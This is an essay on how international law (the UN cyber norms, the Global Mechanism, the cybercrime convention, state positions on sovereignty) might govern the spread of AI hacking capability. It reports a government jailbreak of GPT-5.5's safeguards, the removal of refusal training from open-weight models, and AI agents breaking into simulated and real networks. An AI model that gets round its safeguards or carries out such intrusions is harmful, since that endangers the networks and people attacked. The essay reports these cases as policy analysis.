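# International rules on cyber operations, autonomous weapons and digital sovereignty, and whether they can govern the spread of AI

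## What international rules are, and how AI capabilities spread

Several bodies of international rules bear on the hostile or military use of computers. States have agreed on standards for hacking one another, they have argued since 2014 about weapons that select their own targets, and a growing number of them claim control over the data and digital infrastructure they depend on. Diplomats and legislators wrote most of these rules before artificial intelligence (AI) systems could break into a computer network on their own, and did not intend them to limit who gets such systems. Some governments and researchers now want such limits. Whether the existing rules could provide them depends on what makes a rule binding on a state and on how AI spreads between countries.

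### Kinds of rule

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A state usually consents to be bound in two steps. A representative signs the treaty, and the state later ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. Between signing and ratifying, the state only has to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. A treaty such as the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons, binds only the states that join it. Many treaties also let their parties withdraw.

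Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states behave consistently because they accept that the law requires it, so a courtesy that everyone observes out of habit does not count. Custom binds all states, including those that had no part in forming it, with a narrow exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Custom is hard to prove in cyberspace, where the record of state practice is thin because governments seldom admit to their own intrusions, let alone explain the legal view behind them.

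A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that states have endorsed politically without taking on a legal duty. Breaking one may damage a government's reputation, but it does not by itself make the state legally responsible. However, a norm may restate a duty that already binds states, and it can become customary international law if enough states come to treat it as law.

National and European Union laws can also have effects abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to a foreign company that puts its model on the European market, and American export controls still apply to some chips after they leave the United States. Foreign governments do not consent to these laws, which bind companies and individuals. The laws work only on those who need something from the jurisdiction that made them, such as its customers or technology.

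Many of the forums that negotiate international rules decide by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote if no participating state formally objects. A state can dislike a text and still let it pass. The CCW works this way, and so does the Global Mechanism, the permanent United Nations forum on state conduct in cyberspace that began work in 2026. Consensus keeps the major powers taking part, because no majority can outvote them, but it also lets a single state block or weaken a text. States that want stronger rules can negotiate them in another forum. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

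### Attribution and countermeasures

A rule has little effect unless someone is held responsible for breaking it. In international law, attribution means treating an act as the act of a particular state. The usual reference is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, which are not a treaty, though courts and governments accept much of their content as customary international law. Under the articles, whatever a state's own organs do, such as its army or intelligence service, counts as an act of the state, even when officials exceed their orders. A private group's conduct counts as the state's when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A criminal gang's acts are not attributed to a state merely because the gang operates from its territory.

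Security specialists use the same word differently, to mean finding out who carried out an operation. One doesn't always establish the other. For example, an investigator may trace an intrusion to a particular office and still have no evidence of who ordered it.

A state that suffers a wrong legally attributable to another state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a duty under a trade agreement, and they may be used only to make the wrongdoer comply with the law. The injured state must normally first call on the other state to stop. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law itself. Acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats,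 do not need this justification.

### The routes by which AI spreads

AI diffusion is the spread across borders of AI models, access to them, and the chips and knowledge needed to build them. The central item is the trained model, a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

The most open route is publication, in which a company posts the weights of a model online for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI also listed benefits: private hosting with no data going back to the provider, adaptation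 to particular tasks, and some kinds of safety research that need the weights. A government can order a company to take the file down, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Theft spreads the same kind of file to fewer people. An intelligence service, a criminal group or a disloyal employee copies weights that a company meant to keep private. The company cannot get them back, but the thief has reasons to keep the copy secret, so the weights may spread no further for a time. When the thief works for a government, that state is the obvious one to examine under the law of state responsibility, even if states disagree about when an intrusion is unlawful.

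With paid remote access, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells use of the model over the internet, so it can later strengthen the safeguards or close a customer's account. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then released several updates, although AISI could not confirm that the final version blocked the jailbreak. The maker of an open-weight model cannot update copies that others have already downloaded. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights, are still misused. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal activity with AI has so far used them. A customer whose account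 is closed also keeps whatever the model has already produced.

A rival company can also use those products to collect a stronger model's outputs in bulk and train its own model on them, which engineers call distillation. The provider can cut off the accounts once it notices, but it cannot remove what the second model has learned. It is uncertain how much dangerous skill passes this way. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack (CAISI, 2026). K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and The Decoder offered distillation as a possible explanation. That is conjecture, but it is plausible because a provider that refuses most requests for attack code gives a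 rival few examples to learn from.

Chip sales spread the means to train and run AI models, but not the models themselves. Governments may require companies to get an export licence for these sales. A seller can refuse further shipments, which matters because buyers need newer chips to keep up, but it has little practical chance of recovering chips it has already delivered.

Knowledge spreads when people change employer or country and when research is published, and no one can reverse that. Even a product announcement can spread it. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it disclosed that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is the further training that a developer gives a model after building its base version, so competitors learned for free where Z.ai had found its improvement.

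On most of these routes the actor is a company or a person, which is the first reason international rules fit AI diffusion badly. When a firm publishes weights on its own initiative, international law generally does not attribute that act to its home state. Another government may object, but it cannot lawfully take countermeasures unless the home state has breached an obligation.

### A dangerous capability under test

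A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give serious help with mass harm, such as by breaking into networks on its own or developing biological weapons. AISI's 2026 tests of network attacks show how quickly one such capability can grow. The institute builds simulated company networks and has an AI agent attack them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on computers without a human approving each one.

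AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The improvement between versions is a problem for any rule that requires a model to be inspected only once, at release, because the model's ability changed while its name stayed the same.

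These networks had weak defences and nobody monitoring them. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

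Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several flaws in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A badly configured router let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to protect, a Windows defence for stored passwords was off, and no security team was ready to respond. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority that advises on network defence, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, a human helper or a larger budget might have made the models more effective. The most reliable finding is probably the comparison between models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI system, failed Zero Energy every time.

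Some sceptics doubt that such scores predict harm well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat test results as forecasts. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 through remote access and could change its safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could download an equally capable model.

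### How far behind the open-weight models are

That makes the delay between closed and open-weight models important. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and counts back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The delay rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must exceed the older leader's. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks kept private and leading companies do not always release their best systems.

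In July, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. A long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American institute, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but well short of the strongest closed American models.

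AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and that it supports no conclusions about capabilities other than cyber. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but it used a different measure, Epoch AI's own cyber index, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened.

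With that caution, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a delay of four to seven months would bring comparable cyber ability to open-weight models roughly between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Haigh's own estimate is during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. By comparison, treaty negotiations commonly take years.

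### Useful AI and dangerous capabilities

Useful AI and dangerous capabilities can spread through the same model. A clinic might download a model to summarise patient records, which most governments would welcome, while a gang might download the same file to break into the clinic's network.

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder then repairs the flaw or exploits it, and a model that becomes good at writing software also learns how software fails. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which that model used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's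 agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues from this that open tools which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Both could be right about different defenders, since a technology company can start using a new model immediately, while a hospital may wait months for a software update.

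A company that keeps its model's weights private can try to separate the two uses by answering ordinary programming questions and refusing requests for attacks, though the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows that this separation is imperfect. Once the weights are public, each user decides how to use the model, so a government that wants to stop only the dangerous use has to act before publication. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but, according to The Next Web, does not so far appear to cover open ones.

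## The voluntary norms on state conduct in cyberspace

States already share one commitment against the spread of hacking tools, part of a set of eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations in 2015. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus that December, and two working groups open to every UN member later reaffirmed them, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026). In July 2026, Cuba repeated its objection that the norms lack universal acceptance because not every state took part in writing them, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026). The later endorsements weaken that objection, since Cuba could have blocked them.

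### The eleven norms

Diplomats refer to the norms by their letters in the 2015 report. In summary, a state should:

- (a) cooperate with other states to make the use of information technology more secure and stable;
- (b) consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard attribution is;
- (c) not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology;
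- (d) exchange information and help to prosecute terrorist and criminal uses;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public;
- (g) protect its own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) protect the supply chain of technology products, and seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and techniques;
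- (j) encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies;
- (k) not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams to attack.

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society can't do without, such as electricity, water and hospitals. Each state decides which systems count. In July, Vanuatu asked other governments to accept that its early-warning and disaster-relief systems, which serve 83 islands, are protected.

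Norm (f) covers only operations that a state conducts or knowingly supports "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that intentionally damage infrastructure or impair its use. A government at war could argue that disabling an enemy power station was lawful and so outside the norm. Spying on a power company without disturbing the supply doesn't clearly fall within it either.

Under norm (c), states are expected to take reasonable steps within their capacity once they become aware of a wrongful act or receive a notification in good faith, according to guidance that another UN expert group wrote in 2021. They are not expected to monitor everything on their networks. Japan and some others regard taking these steps as a binding duty of due diligence as well as a norm. Strictly speaking, only states and other subjects of international law commit internationally wrongful acts,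 which would leave out an ordinary criminal gang. Switzerland nevertheless took the broader view in July that states should not be safe havens for ransomware groups. A company that publishes a model's weights commits no internationally wrongful act, even if a gang abroad later uses the model to attack a hospital.

In July, Brazil praised the norms for addressing actions rather than particular technologies, which it sees as the reason they have lasted. A state that shuts down a foreign power grid with an AI agent breaches norm (f) just as it would with human hackers. But because the norms address actions, they hardly cover the spread of technology, and only norm (i) mentions proliferation.

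### Whether a general-purpose AI model is a malicious tool

The 2015 report does not define a malicious tool, so states can read norm (i) in several ways. They could count only tools built to do harm, such as ransomware. They could also count any program as malicious when an attacker uses it, including the administration software on ordinary office computers. Or they could count any tool that can do enough damage, whatever its maker intended.

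Whether GLM-5.3 counts as a malicious tool depends on whether the test is design, use or ability. The open-weight model built working attacks on Firefox from published fixes, but Z.ai offered it as a coding model, so it is not malicious by design. If the test is use, only the copies that attackers run would count, and a government would have no reason to act before publication and little chance to act afterwards. If the test is ability, GLM-5.3 might well qualify. So would the closed models that completed AISI's simulated attacks, which means a government would have to call some of the best-known commercial AI products malicious tools. GLM-5.3's predecessor, which Hugging Face used to defend itself, might also qualify.

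Security firms buy the program Cobalt Strike to imitate attackers and test their clients' defences, and criminals run pirated copies of it. In June 2024 police forces, working with Europol and private companies, took down 593 internet addresses that hosted unlicensed copies but left the licensed product on the market. This approach worked because the vendor chose its customers, so an unlicensed copy was a sign of misuse. Police cannot infer an owner's purpose from possession of an open-weight AI model, because anyone may download one.

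Norm (i) seems best read as covering tools designed for malicious use, because this reading keeps the word "malicious" meaningful and leaves out ordinary security software. On this reading, the norm excludes a general-purpose model but covers a version retrained for fraud and sold to criminals, as well as attack code that a model writes for a criminal customer. Even for these, states have committed only to "seek to prevent" proliferation, and a government with a modest licensing or policing effort could claim to have done so.

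States could widen the norm without adopting a new one. The 2021 guidance explained how to apply each of the eleven norms, and further guidance could treat releasing a model that tests above a certain level of cyber ability as a proliferation risk. That guidance would need consensus, so the countries whose companies publish the models would have to agree to it.

### The Global Mechanism

The second of the open working groups ended on 11 July 2025, when states adopted its final report by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). In it, states listed malicious software among the threats and noted a need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to a summary by IISD, a Canadian policy institute. Earlier drafts went into more detail. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* describes passages on the growing market for commercial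 intrusion tools and on language models that make malware easier to write. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* called the final agreement a breakthrough, but found that negotiators had weakened the language on implementing the norms.

The report's most concrete result was the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16. Earlier UN groups had fixed mandates and spent part of their time arguing over what should come next. The Mechanism is permanent, with a plenary each year for four years and a review conference in the fifth. The first review conference is due in 2030. Two thematic groups meet between plenaries, one on specific security challenges and the other on building capacity in states that lack skills or money. These groups are informal and can only make recommendations. States confirmed the Mechanism's consensus rule at the organisational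 session in March, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT* (2026).

At the same session, states argued at length over who would lead the thematic groups. The Chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, proposed to appoint two co-facilitators for each group. Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted all members to approve the appointments by consensus, while the EU and many others backed the Chair, as Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports. The dispute was partly about substance, because the co-facilitators help shape what the groups discuss and what reaches the plenary.

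López had made her appointments by the first substantive plenary, held from 20 to 24 July 2026, but the argument continued. States adopted the agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries by consensus, according to *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from the EU-backed research project EU Cyber Direct. They did not settle what the thematic groups should discuss. South Korea and Germany proposed ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure, which many delegations had mentioned. China objected that choosing the topics with the most support would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting", according to the United Nations transcript of the second meeting.

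States also disagreed about the participation of outside experts. EU Cyber Direct reports that states' objections, which require no explanation, excluded 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. The EU did explain Estonia's objection to one applicant, the Russian company Positive Technologies, which the EU accuses of supporting Russian cyber operations. Blanket exclusions would especially hamper any work on AI, because the companies that build the models and the researchers who test them know far more about the models' abilities than most foreign ministries do.

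As she closed the plenary, López said she hoped to circulate a proposal for the thematic groups' agenda and topics towards the end of August. She asked delegations not to negotiate every word of it, according to the United Nations transcript of the last meeting. The groups' first meetings are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and their recommendations would go to the 2027 plenary.

### What states said about AI

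Many speakers in July said AI makes existing threats worse. The European Union said attackers were using new models to exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws with no fix yet, almost as soon as anyone discovered them. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation when armies and armed groups build AI into their cyber operations. Switzerland wanted the Mechanism to discuss both malicious uses of AI against critical infrastructure and the manipulation of AI systems. None of these proposals would limit who obtains a capable model.

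China went further, listing AI first among the subjects it said need new norms and calling for "a barrier for the frontier AI models" against security and geopolitical risks. The transcript comes from interpreted speech, and China did not explain whether it meant safeguards inside the models or limits on who may have them. Limits on access would also affect Chinese companies, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models. In the same speech, China opposed politically motivated fragmentation of supply chains, which suggests it would not welcome restrictions on what it can buy.

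The UN's work on AI might be linked to its work on cyber operations, because López also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN process that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EU Cyber Direct sees this as an opportunity but expects the two to run in parallel unless someone deliberately connects them.

### A binding treaty or the existing commitments

Russia pressed for legally binding agreements on information security at the July plenary, according to NAIIS, a Russian association in the field that supports the idea. NAIIS thinks such obligations could also help prevent the proliferation of malicious software and hardware. Cuba made the fullest case of any government, arguing that voluntary norms depend on political will while attacks keep growing in speed and scale, so the norms can only be a step towards a broad treaty with permanent monitoring. Iran instead wants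 more voluntary norms, on matters such as data security and the accountability of private companies, and a formal process for drafting them alongside the work on implementation.

The EU, the Pacific island states, South Korea and others want states to put into practice the norms they have already agreed. They favour a voluntary checklist of practical actions for each norm, which the previous working group drafted but did not finish. Small states take this position partly because they have few staff. Kiribati said it lacked the delegates and the time for an open-ended renegotiation while its national response team was still getting established. Criminals encrypted Tonga's health information system with ransomware last year, and Tonga said the help it received from partners was an example of the existing norms in practice.

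Israel opposed adding norms or negotiating a treaty before states comply with the existing norms. Ukraine answered the argument for a treaty by noting that the UN Charter is legally binding, but this has not stopped Russia from breaching it.

Ukraine's reply shows that making a rule binding does not guarantee compliance, but breach of a treaty would still give the injured state a legal basis for countermeasures, which breach of a voluntary norm alone does not. That advantage depends on the treaty's definitions, and states have not agreed on what a malicious tool is. Western governments have also long suspected that a Russian-backed convention on "information security" would help governments control what people say online. Brazil reasonably holds that the Mechanism has room for both new norms and implementation as long as there is consensus, but requiring consensus lets each side block the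 other.

### The Convention against Cybercrime

States have concluded one binding UN treaty in this area, the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Russia began the campaign for it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 parties signed, including Russia, China, the United Kingdom and the EU. The United States did not sign in Hanoi. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

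Parties to the convention must make it a crime to break into computer systems, intercept private data, or damage data and systems. They must also criminalize computer fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. These duties concern what people and companies do. The convention does not regulate a state's own cyber operations against another state.

Article 11, on the misuse of devices, bears most closely on AI. It covers intentionally making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends the program to be used for such an offence. It exempts authorised security testing. The article would almost certainly not cover a company that publishes a general-purpose model. It could cover a person who strips out a model's safeguards and sells the result as a hacking service. States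 defined this offence by the program's design and the person's intention, which supports reading norm (i) in the same way.

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among others, object most strongly to the convention's rules on evidence. Parties must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was used to commit it. Some governments punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the authorities that severely. Defenders point out that a party may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or certain other characteristics. But refusal is optional, so two repressive governments could still cooperate. Security researchers also worry that a country with a broad law on illegal access could prosecute them for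 finding flaws in good faith.

### The Pall Mall Process

The United Kingdom and France took a narrower approach in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools. It mainly concerns companies that sell governments ready-made tools for breaking into phones and computers, such as spyware. In April 2025 the participants produced a voluntary code of practice for states. Governments that support it pledge to regulate the trade, for example through export licences, to set legal limits and oversight for their own use of the tools, and to avoid buying from irresponsible sellers. They also pledge to consider penalties for those who misuse the tools and support for the victims.

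Twenty-one states endorsed the code at first, most of them European, with Ghana and Japan among the others. Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, was not among them, nor were China, Russia and the United States, though the US State Department soon said it planned to join. A code that leaves out important sellers and buyers can still affect the market, because its supporters are also customers and can stop buying from careless vendors.

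That method only partly transfers to AI. Governments could refuse to buy from an AI developer that sells powerful attack services without checks, but the publisher of a free model may have no government customers to lose, and people can use the model without buying anything. In July, Brazil complained that initiatives outside the UN, which it did not name, were shaping state behaviour in areas that belong to the Global Mechanism. The Pall Mall Process fits that description, although its narrower membership is probably also why it could produce a detailed code within 14 months.

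### The record of compliance

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms, hackers who had broken into three regional power companies in Ukraine remotely opened circuit breakers and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored supply within hours by operating the equipment by hand. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and the defendants have not stood trial. If the charges are right, Russia clearly breached norm (f), which its own expert had helped to write.

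In July 2026, Ukraine told the Global Mechanism that Russian cyberattacks on its energy, telecommunications and transport systems were meant to amplify the effect of missile and drone strikes.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft named and linked to the Chinese state in May 2023, is a harder case. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It used stolen passwords and the systems' own tools, which left few traces. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because many of the targets had little value for ordinary espionage.

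China denies responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in December 2024, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. Even if China was responsible, it could say that it had damaged nothing and that the water and power kept flowing. Read literally, norm (f) does not forbid a state to prepare an attack. Most people would still say that hiding in a foreign water company's network for years defeats the norm's purpose, and this gap between the norm's wording and its purpose matters more than any technical breach.

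Defenders of the norms argue that a breached norm can still shape conduct. Governments that carry out cyber operations against civilian power supplies deny them and almost never claim a right to conduct them. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about binding custom in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which held that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. Denying the facts is weaker evidence that a state accepts a rule, because governments also lie to avoid sanctions or protect their methods.

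Norms also give states an agreed standard to cite when they respond to another state's conduct. In July 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on people and companies that it accused of supporting Russian cyber operations, and told the Mechanism that the use of such proxies contradicted the norms on territory and critical infrastructure. The norms let the EU appeal to a commitment that Russia had also accepted, though the EU might well have acted without them.

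There is little evidence that voluntary commitments have reduced hacking. The best-known possible example is the promise China and the United States made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the promise, and FireEye also pointed to Chinese military reforms and American pressure. The promise may have helped, but unlike the eleven norms, it was part of a deal backed by the threat of sanctions.

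Secrecy further weakens the norms, because a government that breaks norm (f) undetected faces no consequences, and Volt Typhoon stayed hidden in some networks for years. By contrast, everyone can see an open-weight model on the day it is published. If a norm barred the release of models above a tested level of cyber ability, other states could therefore notice a breach much sooner than they notice most intrusions. Such a norm would not address stolen weights or models that an intelligence service keeps for itself.

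## Sovereignty in cyberspace: when an intrusion is unlawful

None of the eleven norms clearly forbids an intelligence service from breaking into a company's servers and copying a model's weights. Whether binding law forbids it depends mainly on sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. UN expert groups agreed in 2013 and 2015 that sovereignty applies to what states do with information technology. Governments still disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no damage violates sovereignty, and some doubt that violating sovereignty online is unlawful in itself.

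### Force, intervention and sovereignty

Older prohibitions, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, cover the gravest operations. Governments commonly apply the ban to a cyber operation whose scale and effects resemble those of a conventional attack. Austria gives the example of an operation that badly damages a power station and blacks out much of a country for hours, according to *National position of Austria (2024)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn that collects such statements. France holds that penetrating military systems to compromise French defences could also be a use of force, even without physical damage, according to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*.

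International law also prohibits intervention, which means coercing another state over a matter it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Changing the result of a foreign election is the standard example. The ban does not cover hostile conduct without coercion, such as ordinary spying.

"Sovereignty as a rule" is the view that a cyber operation that violates another state's sovereignty breaches international law, even if it involves no force or coercion. In its *Basic Position of the Government of Japan on International Law* (2021), Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs bases this rule on older cases. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and, separately, that American flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. This suggests that sovereignty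 adds something to the ban on intervention. But an aircraft physically enters another state's airspace, while a hacker abroad sends only data, so it is unclear from the judgment how the rule applies online.

### Any unauthorised access

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, takes the strictest position. In January 2024 it declared that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however slight the harm (CCDCOE, *Common position of the African Union (2024)*). The AU argued that requiring a minimum level of harm would in practice favour "the most powerful States", a phrase it took from the Court's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), a supportive commentary on the law blog Opinio Juris, calls this position pure sovereignty.

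The strict rule protects ministries, hospitals and AI companies from the moment an intruder gets in. It also prohibits nearly everything an intelligence service does in foreign networks without consent. The African Union expressly applies the rule to law enforcement, so one country's police may not enter a server in another country to shut down a criminal operation, even if doing so causes no damage.

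France took a similar position in 2019, holding that a foreign state breaches French sovereignty by any cyberattack on French digital systems, or by producing any effects on French territory by digital means. Jack Kenny (2021), in *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty*, points out that the French document defines a cyberattack by the intention to damage the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data. Copying a secret file would qualify because it damages the file's confidentiality. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) also reads the French position as covering mere penetration of a system. France judges the gravity of each breach before deciding how to respond.

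Austria belongs to this group less clearly. In 2024 it wrote that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against companies, "may also" violate sovereignty, but in its example the victim had to shut down its foreign ministry's computer system to clean it. Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* finds other signs that Austria leans towards the strict view. Spying on a private company usually neither damages territory nor interferes with government, so Austria may regard the access itself as the violation. Austria also holds that the law of countermeasures cannot justify hiding malicious code in foreign networks as a precaution, which implies that doing so needs a justification.

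### Access with certain effects

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, set out a middle position. It reflects the views of legal experts whom CCDCOE brought together, not those of governments. The experts concluded that a remote operation can violate a state's sovereignty if it infringes territorial integrity seriously enough, which usually means causing physical damage or making equipment stop working. It can also violate sovereignty if it interferes with or takes over an inherently governmental function, such as holding elections or enforcing the law. The experts could not agree on whether planting malicious code that has not yet had any effect violates sovereignty.

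Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland have endorsed this understanding, according to Just Security. Germany largely agrees, and adds that negligible effects do not by themselves violate sovereignty. Japan's position is harder to classify. Japan says that damaging or disabling critical infrastructure may violate sovereignty, but it doesn't say that anything less is lawful.

The effects test prohibits sabotage but allows espionage, and perhaps even a long, quiet presence in a foreign network. Masahiro Kurosaki notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that Japan now relies on this freedom, because its active cyber defence framework authorises officials to enter and neutralise hostile systems remotely. Kurosaki is a professor of international law at Tohoku University and chairs a study group for Japan's defence ministry.

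### No separate rule

The British government does not accept that sovereignty has become a separate rule for cyber operations. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, then attorney general Suella Braverman argued that a prohibition must be clearly established before it can bind states. She considered the general concept of sovereignty too weak a basis for any prohibition beyond the one on intervention.

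Braverman compensated by reading coercion broadly enough to include depriving a state of control over matters it may freely decide, even if the attacker demands nothing specific. Her examples included making hospital computers fail, cutting power to homes, disrupting tax collection and altering an election count. The British position therefore protects essential services and elections while leaving British agencies free to enter foreign systems quietly.

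That freedom created a dilemma for the United Kingdom in 2018, when it accused Russian military intelligence of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law". Kenny cites two scholars, Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who asked which rule Russia had broken if it had not violated a rule of sovereignty. Most states reject the British view, according to a commentary published by Lawfare, an American site on law and security. Henning Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, describes an emerging consensus that sovereignty is a rule and says the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, are among those challenging it. But two of the five, Canada and New Zealand, accept the rule in some form.

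The United States has not specified precisely when a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, left the question open in 2016 (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). In CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2021)*, the United States holds that a remote operation in another country is not unlawful in itself but could be "in certain circumstances", which it does not define.

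The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, had come closer to the British view a year earlier. According to CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2020)*, he saw too little consistent practice that states accept as law to conclude that customary law generally prohibits intrusions short of force or intervention. Washington thus keeps its freedom to operate abroad and can still call a particular foreign intrusion unlawful, although the accused state could fairly ask which circumstances make it so.

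### Theft and data poisoning under each test

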